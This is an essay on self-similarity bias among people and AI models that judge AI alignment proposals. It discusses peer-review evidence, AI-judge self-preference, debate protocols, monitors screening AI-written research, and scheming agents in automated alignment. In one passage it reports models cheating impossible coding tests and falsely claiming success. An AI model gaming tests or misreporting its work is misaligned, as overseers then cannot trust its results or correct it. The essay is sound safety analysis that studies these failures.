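# Self-similarity bias in judging AI alignment proposals: whether evaluators favour work and models that resemble themselves

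## Who judges alignment proposals and what it means for a proposal to resemble its judge

Self-similarity bias is an evaluator's tendency to rate something more highly than its quality warrants because it resembles the evaluator. An evaluator here is any person, panel, institution or AI model whose judgment determines which proposals or systems win acceptance, money or trust. The bias matters in AI safety because evaluators decide which methods for keeping AI systems under control to support. If a judge and an author share a mistaken assumption, the judge may like the proposal because of that assumption and miss the flaw. No published study appears to have measured this directly in an institution that judges AI safety work. The existing evidence comes from scientific peer review and from experiments with language models that grade text, both of which differ from a panel weighing a proposal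 for safe AI.

### What an alignment proposal looks like

Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, adds in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the systems should cause no harmful side effects and that humans should keep control of them. An alignment proposal is a claim that some method will help with this, supported by reasons, though what counts as a reason varies a great deal.

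In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested proposals experimentally on ten known faults of language models, including deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. Each proposal was a training method, which its author wrote up as a short paper before any results were available. The model was then trained with that method for about half an hour on one processor, and an evaluation program scored it on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method closed, so raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale ending at 1 scored one half. The program combined these scores by their geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. It also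 disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem, without training a model. It assumes that people cannot check very complex AI work line by line, so two AI systems debate the work and a human settles one small point at the end. In earlier versions of debate, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side could find the flaw. In the new protocol, one system, the prover, splits the problem into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it cannot find one, it loses. The proof shows that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than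 the prover. An honest prover also wins if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not overturn the conclusion.

Someone judging the training method looks at scores and asks whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Someone judging the debate protocol has to check a proof and then decide whether real arguments about AI systems are stable. Even the proof needed correcting, because the definition of stability in an earlier preprint led to an error in the main theorem. The paper's last three authors found and fixed the error.

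### Who does the judging

Grant panels decide which work gets done at all. One large funder is the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that UK AISI set up with other governments, companies and philanthropies. Its first round made 60 awards from more than 800 applications. UK AISI assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then expert reviewers and a moderation board reviewed the shortlisted full proposals. UK AISI also has its own research programme, with an initial focus on honesty and on asymptotic guarantees, mathematical assurances that hold in the limit, for instance of enough training.

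Journals and conferences decide what counts as established. The editors of the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, ask whether an article's claims are correct, whether it advances principled understanding of intelligent systems, and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Safety teams inside AI laboratories have more immediate power, since their verdict bears on whether a model is deployed. They have to make what *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to judge how likely an AI system is to be safe.

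The newest kind of evaluator is the AI judge, a language model asked to score, rank or accept the output of people or other models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The user gives the model a question, one or more answers and a set of criteria. The model may write out its reasoning and then score a single answer, for example from 1 to 10 for accuracy and clarity. It may also pick the better of two answers or grade an answer against a reference solution. Software then extracts the score or label from the model's text and, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes, may combine several runs to reduce randomness.

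AI judges already screen work in alignment research. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, write the training methods, and monitors running on the same model approve or reject each one. One monitor reads the code to check that the method uses no benchmark data and does not copy a stronger model. Another rejects the method if the code differs materially from the write-up. The monitors judge only honesty and compliance. Benchmarks measure merit, but language models also grade the free-form answers on some of them.

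### Why the right verdict is hard to know

Ground truth is the correct verdict, known independently of the evaluator under test. It is easy to get for a spelling checker but usually hard to get for an alignment proposal, and Bowkis and colleagues explain why. The most important alignment methods are meant for systems more capable than people, and nobody can safely test a method by giving such a system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers can reliably test their methods only on weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch because their intentions often appear in their written reasoning. A method that works on these models may fail on more capable ones.

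So researchers measure stand-ins. They run honesty tests, look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, or study model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Someone must then judge how much they can infer from the result about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what a stand-in implies is one of the harder fuzzy tasks, because human judgement goes wrong systematically on it, so adding more reviewers of the same kind would not obviously help.

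Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. The delay in correcting this error was not dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on correcting their errors as safely, because the experiment that reveals a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system.

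Computer science poses a separate obstacle. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results on formal verification, including one on checking whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. For one common class of neural network, this problem is NP-hard, so no known procedure solves every case quickly. For systems as general as a full computer, it is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the answer. These results rule out a universal test, but it may still be possible to verify particular properties of restricted systems.

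Some proposals can therefore be checked against ground truth more easily than others. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because public benchmarks for them already exist, and the leading method for each fault beat the untreated model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. A panel comparing two ways of reducing deception in a small model should use this kind of check. But the paper on the same study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the evaluations as only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and reports that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. The treated models had roughly two to seven billion parameters, and the follow-up runs went no higher than 72 billion. Whether the results extend to systems that outperform human researchers remains a matter of opinion, and a judge's own assumptions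 can have the most influence on questions of that kind.

### Misaligned evaluators

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem in machine learning as the gap between the objective people care about and the proxy that a model learns from. Similarly, an evaluator is misaligned when the criteria it uses depart systematically from the question it should answer, which here is whether a proposal would make AI safe. A reviewer who rewards elegant proofs regardless of what they prove, or rising benchmark scores regardless of what the benchmarks measure, is misaligned in this sense, even without any bad intent.

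Self-similarity bias is one way an evaluator can be misaligned. Another is a preference for long documents, which has nothing to do with resemblance. A test showing that a panel's verdicts are poor therefore doesn't show that the panel has self-similarity bias.

### Four kinds of resemblance

Work resembles its judge most closely when the judge wrote it, or when judge and author are copies of one model, as with the Claude agents and monitors above. An AI judge's bias towards its own output is called self-preference, or sometimes "self-enhancement bias" (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). A judge can show this bias without knowing whose work it is reading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, AI judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even with the names hidden.

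Judge and author may instead belong to the same social network, as colleagues, co-authors or people who cite each other. Alignment is a small field, so such ties are hard to avoid. For example, Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the debate paper, was chief scientist of UK AISI, and sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Journal, whose advisers do not normally handle papers. This pattern is called homophily, the tendency of similar people or works to be linked. Homophily describes connections and does not by itself show that anyone judged unfairly.

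A school of thought is a group of researchers, who may never have met, who share assumptions about which questions matter and which methods give valid answers. The Alignment Journal's scope states one such set of assumptions unusually explicitly. Its editors welcome protocols with an analysed guarantee, and the debate paper fits that description well. They decline without review any unprincipled training technique justified mainly by its performance, which would probably exclude many of the methods in the Chen study. Machine-learning conferences may have the opposite preference. In *an alignment journal coming soon*, the journal's managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel, say that those conferences are less likely to accept work that does not raise scores on an accepted benchmark, though as founders of a rival venue they have a motive to think so.

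People inside a school of thought often cannot see its assumptions. One reader of that announcement objected that it took for granted the worldview of LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment discussion happens, and the reply was that the organisers simply tend to talk that way. Funders face the same difficulty. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* runs from the most theoretical topics to the most empirical, and covers some in far more detail than others. A note on the page says this is not a ranking, since much of the difference reflects what the staff and their collaborators have worked on so far. Two of the fund's advisers praise provable guarantees as fundamental, but other advisers speak for cognitive science or for technical study of the risks, so the board does not belong to one school.

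The remaining kind of resemblance is making the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models can each answer half of a test correctly but fail on completely different questions, so equal accuracy does not make them alike. If they instead share errors, giving the same wrong answers to the same questions, either model is liable to mark those answers correct when grading the other. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem in alignment, where ten papers each present evidence that a new system is safe but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. A reviewer who also holds that theory will count ten pieces of evidence when there may be little more than one.

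These kinds of resemblance overlap, but one occurs without another often enough that they need separate names. Two colleagues in one laboratory may belong to opposed schools of thought, and models from rival companies may make the same errors. An organiser who bars reviewers from judging their co-authors addresses resemblance through social networks but not the other three kinds.

Sharing assumptions is also different from sharing goals. Two researchers who both want safe AI can disagree completely on whether a benchmark result is evidence of it. A company eager to release a product and a critic eager to stop it can both trust the same flawed test. The worry about an AI judge's goals is that it might be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and pass dangerous work on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors would get through even without scheming. When asked about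 money from AI laboratories, the Alignment Journal's organisers spoke of conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure on every affected paper. Those measures address people who stand to gain, so they would not catch a reviewer who honestly shares an author's mistake and gains nothing from it.

### Why a high acceptance rate is not yet bias

An evaluator that accepts similar work far more often than dissimilar work may not be biased, because the similar work may be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a strong AI model judging its own answers against those of a much weaker model can prefer its own every time and be right every time. They define bias as the rate at which the judge prefers its own answer minus the rate at which that answer is better.

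Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 70 of them, but it votes for its own answer on 80. The bias is the difference, 10 percentage points. This is a net figure, because the judge can err in both directions. It might have wrongly voted for its own answer on 17 of the 30 questions where that answer was worse, and wrongly voted against it on 7 of the 70 where it was better, for a net gain of 10 votes.

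Even the 17 votes may not be favouritism. A model tends to grade badly on the questions it answers badly, so it will sometimes pick the wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also show the judge an equally poor answer from a different model, and count only the extra votes the judge gives its own answers. If the judge would have given the other model's poor answers 15 votes on those 30 questions, the remaining two votes suggest self-preference.

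The same question arises, with less evidence to settle it, when a grant panel of theorists funds mostly theory. More theorists may have applied, or their proposals may have been stronger. The panel may also be able to judge quality clearly only in its own field, which calls for reviewers with different expertise more than for fairer ones. MacKinlay and Riedel's announcement drew a question about philosophy papers, and the answer was that a journal can review a field well only if it has a good editor in that field. Separating these explanations from bias requires knowing the acceptance rate that the proposals deserved. Roytburg and colleagues could get the equivalent figure for the AI judge from mathematics problems with known answers, but nobody has it for most alignment proposals.

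## Why shared assumptions could lead a judge to favour similar proposals

A panel of theorists might fund mostly theory because it likes theory, because it misses mistakes its members would also make, or because it can tell good theory from bad. All three would produce the same list of grants. The first two are forms of self-similarity bias, while the third is a legitimate reason to prefer familiar work, since the panel knows more about it.

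### Taste, shared error and better information

Suppose a panel's members believe that honesty tests reveal how a model will behave in real use, and an applicant proposes a training method that raises scores on those tests. Taste is at work if the panel gives extra credit because this is the sort of research its members do, even where they can see weaknesses. The panel and the applicant share an error if the belief is false, for example because models recognise the tests and behave better during them, and neither thinks to question it. But the members may also have better information, because they have run such tests for years and know which ones give unreliable scores, so they can spot a careless study in minutes.

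The right response depends on why the panel favours a similar proposal. Written criteria may reduce the influence of taste, because the members can already see the weaknesses they are forgiving. They do little about a shared error, because members who sincerely look for flaws will still miss it. If the panel has better information, its preference is right, and the remedy is wider expertise.

In practice the three occur together. Researchers usually learn a field's skills and its assumptions from the same teachers and papers, so a researcher who is good at spotting faulty honesty tests may also be slow to doubt that such tests are informative.

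### The argument, premise by premise

Taste needs little argument. A judge that gives extra credit for familiarity will let through more familiar work, flawed and sound alike, even if all its assumptions are true. Shared error depends on more:

1. The judge cannot check a proposal against ground truth, so it relies partly on its own assumptions.
2. Some of those assumptions are false, and a proposal that rests on a false one can have a fatal flaw as a result.
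3. A judge that holds the false assumption is less likely to notice that flaw than a judge that does not.
4. The judge does not make up for this by treating similar work more strictly in other ways.
5. Nothing else exposes the flaw before the verdict takes effect.

If all five hold, the judge will accept flawed proposals more often when they share its assumptions, and people will act on the result.

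How much a judge relies on its own assumptions depends on the proposal. A benchmark or a proof can settle some questions about the proposal, but assumptions matter most when the judge decides whether the result is relevant to a system more capable than the people who built it.

Some assumptions in alignment are almost certainly false, because the schools of thought contradict one another. Nobody can say with confidence which ones, though, and a false assumption doesn't always make a proposal fail. For example, a training method may work for reasons its author has misunderstood.

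The argument depends mostly on the claim that a judge overlooks flaws in what it already believes. Reviewers often find deep flaws by asking a question that the author did not ask, and a reviewer who shares the author's belief has no reason to ask it. Still, a reviewer who knows that an assumption is controversial can test it anyway, and an outsider who rejects the assumption may understand the work too poorly to find the flaw. How much more a sceptic catches has to be measured, which is easier with AI models because researchers can compare the questions that two models get wrong.

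Rivalry between researchers in neighbouring areas, discussed below, might make judges stricter with similar work, which could cancel the effect. The final premise fails wherever mistakes show up quickly. For example, if a method for making a small model more honest does not work, someone can find out by running it on a new test. But a mistaken argument that a very capable system is safe may be discovered only after the system is released.

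### What a blind spot does to acceptance rates

In a hypothetical example, a judge receives 100 proposals, 50 that share its assumption and 50 that don't. Each group has 30 sound proposals and 20 fatally flawed ones, so neither deserves better treatment. The judge passes every sound proposal, but it catches only 40% of the flaws in the group that shares its assumption, compared with 80% in the other.

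The judge rejects 8 flawed proposals from the familiar group and accepts the other 12 along with the 30 sound ones, for a total of 42 out of 50, or 84%. It rejects 16 flawed proposals from the unfamiliar group and accepts the other 34 proposals, or 68%. Flawed proposals make up 29% of the familiar ones it accepts and 12% of the unfamiliar ones. The judge never gives a proposal credit for being familiar, and its members could honestly say that they rejected every proposal in which they saw a flaw.

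The gap between the two acceptance rates depends on how common flaws are. If a fraction *f* of proposals is flawed and the judge catches a fraction *c* of the flaws, it accepts 1 − *fc* of the proposals, and *f*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *fc*) of those are flawed. The gap is *f* times the difference in catch rates, here 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percentage points. If only 5% of proposals were flawed, the same difference in catch rates would produce a gap of two points.

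Now suppose the judge also turns down some sound proposals because they look strange to it, whether from taste or from lack of knowledge.

| Group | Sound, accepted | Flawed, accepted | Acceptance rate | Flawed share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 30 | 12 | 84% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar, all sound work passes | 30 | 4 | 68% | 12% |
| Unfamiliar, a third of sound work rejected | 20 | 4 | 48% | 17% |
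| Unfamiliar, two thirds of sound work rejected | 10 | 4 | 28% | 29% |

In the bottom row, the judge is both unfair to unfamiliar work and likely to miss flaws in familiar work, yet accepted projects from the two groups fail at the same rate. Following up only on funded projects would therefore not reveal the bias. The missing evidence is how the rejected proposals would have turned out, which funders seldom learn.

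The pattern is different when a judge prefers familiar work because it has better information about it. Suppose each field has 30 sound proposals and 20 flawed ones. In the familiar field, the judge passes all the sound proposals and catches 80% of the flawed ones. In the unfamiliar field, it passes half of the sound proposals and catches 40% of the flawed ones. It still favours familiar work, accepting 68% of it and 54% of the unfamiliar work. But 12% of the familiar work it accepts is flawed, compared with 44% of the unfamiliar work, so the preference is a reasonable response to what the judge knows.

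Extra reviewers help only if they miss different flaws. If three reviewers each catch 40% of flaws independently, and one objection is enough to reject a proposal, together they catch about 78%. If all three miss the same flaws, they catch 40%, the same as one reviewer alone.

### When the winners become the judges

People who win grants publish more, become senior and receive invitations to review. If a panel's unexamined assumption influences who wins, the winners may carry it into the next panel.

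That alone won't let one school dominate. In the first version of the example, 42 of the 76 accepted proposals (55%) share the judge's assumption. If everyone on the old panel held that assumption, a new panel that represented the accepted applicants proportionally would be far more mixed, because half of all applicants did not hold it.

The loop becomes more serious if the pool of applicants also changes, because rejected researchers may leave the field or learn to write what the panel likes, and newcomers may train with the winners. Suppose the panel keeps its outlook and the assumption is as common among each round's applicants as it was among the previous round's winners. The odds that an applicant shares the assumption then grow by a factor of 84/68, about 1.24, in every round, so the share rises from 50% to 74% after five rounds. If the panel also rejects a third of sound unfamiliar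 work, the factor is 1.75 and the share reaches 84% after three rounds.

In the slower case, panel members might not notice that the flawed share of accepted work rises from 21% to 25% over the five rounds. The overall acceptance rate also rises, from 76% to 80%, which could easily look like improvement in the field.

Bringing in somebody new doesn't automatically stop a panel from favouring proposals that share its assumptions, because the panel has to choose that person. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the general point that it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident amateur. Wentworth expects a client without that expertise to be at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide problems, as a real expert.

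Several things could stop the loop. A second funder with different assumptions can keep the other school funded, and a panel can recruit judges who never depended on its grants. Paying people to find flaws in accepted work would give them a reason to question the shared belief. Visible failure is the most effective, since it can change what the judges believe as well as who they are, but waiting for it is the riskiest option for alignment researchers. The loop remains a hypothesis for alignment funding, and testing it would take records of who applied, who won and who later judged.

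### Ten papers that rest on one theory

Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar loop among AI systems. In the research programme they sketch, many copies of an AI agent, Agent N, work with people on aligning its successor, Agent N+1. The programme ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the work at each step. Even if the first agent is harmless, a mistake in one assessment can result in an unsafe agent working on the next assessment.

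Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. They reliably recognise buses in photographs, for example, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus. They are much less reliable at inferring what an honesty test implies about a dangerous system, or at combining many studies whose uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues also include steering a whole body of research and deciding which directions deserve resources, which is much of a grant panel's job.

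A single study may be wrong because an agent that learned from flawed human feedback repeats the flaw. Even if every study is right within its stated uncertainty, the person or agent who combines them may mistake one shared source of doubt for several independent ones.

They trace related uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may share weights, architecture and training data, and those that learned from the same reward model (a program that scores answers during training) inherit its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and studies share methods, concepts and assumptions. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity, but others are harder to find, because a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair within it is independent. The links can also change suddenly. If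 Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside would fail at the same time.

The ten papers in their example might all rest on the persona selection model, a recent theory of why AI assistants behave in human-like ways. Suppose that, if the theory is right, each paper's test always clears a harmless agent and clears a scheming agent half the time. An evaluator who starts from even odds and has no doubts about the theory will put the chance of scheming at about 0.1% after ten clear results. Another evaluator, who allows a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and that the tests would therefore clear any agent, will put it at about 9%, and an eleventh paper of the same kind would barely lower that figure. Both have read the same papers and found no errors, and they differ only in how firmly they share the authors' assumption that the theory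 is right.

Human research has these weaknesses too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be worse. Agents may be more alike than human researchers, and they can produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry and cannot trace how the studies depend on each other. Some solutions may involve arguments that no human can follow. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so alerting the model that it is being tested. If agents start to design the measures of success, one faulty measure will damage all the research that tries to improve on it.

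Optimisation pressure may matter most for self-similarity bias. Training on human feedback rewards an agent for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Even if the agent and the reviewer did not start out alike, repeated selection by one reviewer can fit the agent's mistakes to that reviewer's blind spots. However, a dissimilar reviewer is not always better, because a human can also miss an error when the agent is so unlike a human that its mistakes are unfamiliar.

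The paper argues its case without measuring how strongly errors correlate among agents or reviewers. For current systems, it cites outside reports of convincing but false proofs, oversold work and models that game their tests, along with figures from developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch, so their claim that dangerous errors will escape notice is a forecast. Irving, one of the paper's writers, helped develop debate as a safety method, yet the paper concludes that existing debate protocols cannot properly combine correlated evidence. This counts against the simple explanation that researchers favour approaches like their own.

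Decision-makers could protect themselves by discounting AI-written research, as some readers of the paper expect them to. Ten weak papers would then change their views only slightly. But people who discount new evidence stay close to their existing beliefs, so two panels with different starting assumptions would keep reaching different verdicts.

### Is it easier to judge a proposal than to write one?

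The damage a blind spot does depends partly on how well people can judge alignment work. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, proposed that AI should produce most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it. He relied on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, football fans can see which team is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. He also gave exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine, and people who buy nutritional supplements can't easily tell whether the supplements work.

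Leike's evidence from research came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had two committees review some of the same papers. A paper typically takes at least a few months to write, perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk. The 77% is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since committees from one research community could both accept a popular mistake. Leike claimed only that reviewing is easier than writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and left open whether such papers advance knowledge.

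His other argument is harder to dismiss. If people cannot recognise good alignment work, human research has the same problem, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it.

Critics answered in the discussion under Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). One objected that a search for proposals that look good to a reviewer will also find proposals that fool the reviewer. Another illustrated this with numbers. Among all texts of a certain length, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. Narrowing the promising ones to the correct ones takes a hundred successive halvings, and ranking the proposals by how promising they look does none of that narrowing.

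A defender replied that this counting argument would apply equally to human authors, most of whom don't produce persuasive nonsense. The defender thought that fooling a reader is easier when the evaluation is short, but that over a long evaluation with informed critics, doing good work rapidly becomes easier than faking it. In the same discussion, Leike gave up the strongest version of his claim. He thought it unlikely that unaided people would reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, and relied instead on the claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

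The participants also disagreed about cryptography. One argued that most of the work behind AES, a standard encryption method, went into learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand, and guessed that designing the cipher itself took about a tenth as much effort. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. The defender said that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack, is still easier than inventing one. Both could be right, since researchers may need decades to learn what to check and then be able to check each new design quickly. Alignment researchers are probably still learning what to check.

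Wentworth argued that someone who commissions work on a problem they don't understand may fail to get it solved and never notice, and that trial and error cannot fix a failure nobody notices. A reviewer, in a review published with his post, replied that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a cautious client could still benefit. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth guessed that he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, differed largely because they disagreed about whether solutions are generally easy to check.

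Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research, one of the plans that inspired the programme in Bowkis and colleagues, sorts the research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model deceives users. Some resembles ordinary science, where experiments need interpretation but people have a fairly good record of telling right from wrong. The rest is conceptual. Neither experiments nor proofs help much with it, so people can only think and argue, as in philosophy or forecasts of the distant future. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual work because people's disagreements about it tend to persist. He is cautiously optimistic that AI could first take over the experimental work and then use it to test and improve methods for judging conceptual work.

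He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, but may have much less reason to think so of an AI system.

One objection to Carlsmith's optimism is that ordinary science can rest on hidden assumptions. For example, two experiments may give repeatable but very different times for how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical signal, because one of them is measuring something else. Repeating both will confirm both numbers, so somebody has to suspect the assumption. Carlsmith rightly answers that experiments can test the suspicion once somebody has it, but a shared assumption can prevent anyone from having it. A reviewer can check a claim that a paper has a particular gap far more easily than a claim that it has none.

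Self-similarity bias concerns which mistakes a judge misses, a separate question from the dispute over how good evaluation is overall. The judge in the worked example catches 24 of the 40 flaws, or 60%, with far less effort than it would have needed to write the proposals. Leike's principle might hold for that judge, even though 12 of the 16 flaws it misses are in work that shares its assumption. More recently, as head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, Leike told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. This would address the worry about finding mistakes too late, provided that the mistakes at each step are found while they are still small.

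### Agreement, rivalry and different goals

A competent judge's agreement is some evidence that a proposal is good. If people who hold an assumption have usually been right, proposals that share it are more likely to be sound. The worked example leaves this out because it gives both groups the same proportion of flaws. If only 20% of the familiar proposals were flawed, a judge with the same blind spot would accept 92% of them, and 13% of those accepted would be flawed, almost the same as the 12% among accepted unfamiliar proposals. Most of the judge's preference for familiar proposals would then be deserved.

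However, someone has to establish that lower figure without relying on the judge's confidence in its own assumption, because a judge with a false assumption may be just as confident. A useful track record would consist of cases where the assumption affected the verdict and the correct verdict later became known. Years of accurate verdicts on small models would provide little evidence about an assumption that matters only for much more capable ones.

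Researchers may also be harder on work similar to their own, because they compete with the people who do it for money and credit and know where its weak points are. Studies of scientific peer review have tested for this, and their results differ between settings. In the worked example, rivalry would remove the gap if it raised the judge's catch rate on familiar work to 80%. But a rival gains most from pointing out errors that the rest of the field will recognise, such as a missing control or a weak baseline. Attacking a shared assumption would also damage the rival's own work. A panel can therefore be severe on the details of familiar proposals without questioning the assumptions it shares with them.

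Evaluators can depart from the right criteria in many ways, and two of them favour the same flawed proposal only if their departures coincide on it. We therefore shouldn't expect misaligned evaluators to favour misaligned work in general. For example, a reviewer who rewards any elegant proof and one who rewards any rising benchmark score would each probably reject what the other likes. Similarly, two AI systems with different bad goals have no general reason to help each other. An AI judge might deliberately favour a similar system if it expected to gain from that system's success, but shared errors could lead it to do so even without that motive.

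## Telling favouritism from expertise in scientific peer review

For decades, journals and funders in other sciences have recorded who reviewed what, and researchers have used those records to test for favouritism. The simplest test compares applicants who have a tie to a reviewer with applicants who have none. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) describes two such studies of a Swedish competition for postdoctoral fellowships in medicine. Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that applicants who shared an institution with a reviewer received a bonus of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2007, Sandström and Hällsten found that the same tie raised scores by 15% in a later group of applicants.

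Such a bonus may be a favour to a colleague, or it may reflect something relevant the reviewer knows, for example that the applicant reliably finishes difficult experiments. Later researchers tried to separate these explanations by holding part of the situation fixed.

### Camps among reviewers

Reviewers may favour people who think as they do, even people who work for a different employer. Travis and Collins called this cognitive particularism in 1991, after studying how committees awarded physics grants. Committee members thought it essential to know which camp a referee came from before judging the referee's report. When every report on one proposal came from a single camp, a member complained that the referees "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked the organisers for more reports. In this case experienced scientists expected camps to matter and tried to correct for them,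 but the episode doesn't show how much camps change the scores.

Personal taste can have a similar effect. Michèle Lamont's 2009 book on funding panels in the humanities and social sciences quotes an evaluator who liked a project about food, possibly because it resonated with their own life. The evaluator worried that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you".

An experiment published by the psychologist Michael Mahoney in 1977 came closer to isolating the effect of belief. Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical position. Because the procedures were the same, knowing more about them cannot explain the difference. But some of the extra severity may have been justified, since a reviewer with good evidence for a theory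 can reasonably ask more of a result that contradicts it.

### Reviewers who judge only validity

Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary reviewing, on a much larger scale. They chose *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge whether the science is valid and to ignore novelty and importance. It publishes online, has no fixed number of places and accepts about 70% of submissions, so approving one paper doesn't push out another. Reviewers there should have little reason to favour certain topics or to help a friend beat competitors. They also judge finished manuscripts, which should contain all the evidence they need, so private knowledge about the authors should matter less than it does for a fellowship application.

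The researchers obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts from 2011 and 2012. They built a network of 1.8 million scientists, linking any two who had written a paper together. Reviewers who had written with at least one of a manuscript's authors were at distance 1, those who had not but shared a co-author with one were at distance 2, and everyone else was at distance 3 or more. Reviewers could see the authors' names. The researchers scored each recommendation as 1 for rejection, 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision or 4 for acceptance.

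Across all first-round reviews, scores were 0.195 points higher for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors. When the researchers compared only reviewers of the same manuscript, the difference fell to 0.088. More than half of the original difference therefore came from the manuscripts, perhaps because editors send better or more conventional papers to closer reviewers. After the researchers also adjusted for each reviewer's prominence and number of co-authors, the difference was 0.107, about an eighth of the standard deviation of first-round scores. This effect is small for a single review, and distance and these controls together explain less than 1% of the variation among reviewers of the same manuscript. The effect on recommendations to reject is larger. In a statistical model, the chance that a reviewer would recommend rejection was 7.1% for co-authors and 20.4% for the most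 distant reviewers.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.193 in the first round. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so reviewers of the same paper disagreed about 81% as much as they would have if their scores had nothing to do with the paper. Agreement is about as low at journals that also judge novelty and importance. Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of manuscript review and found an average of 0.17 on a similar measure. If the *PLOS ONE* reviewers followed their instructions, taste in topics can't be the main reason that reviewers disagree.

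Disagreement on this scale need not come from some reviewers being generally harsher than others. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement and differences between applications for 24.1%, while 55.2% was unexplained. The researchers had expected hand-picked subject experts to agree with each other more than ordinary panel members did, but they agreed slightly less. The analysis covered reviewers' age and gender but not their school of thought. Disagreement between two schools over an application would therefore be counted in the applications' share or the unexplained share, and these figures don't show how often it happened.

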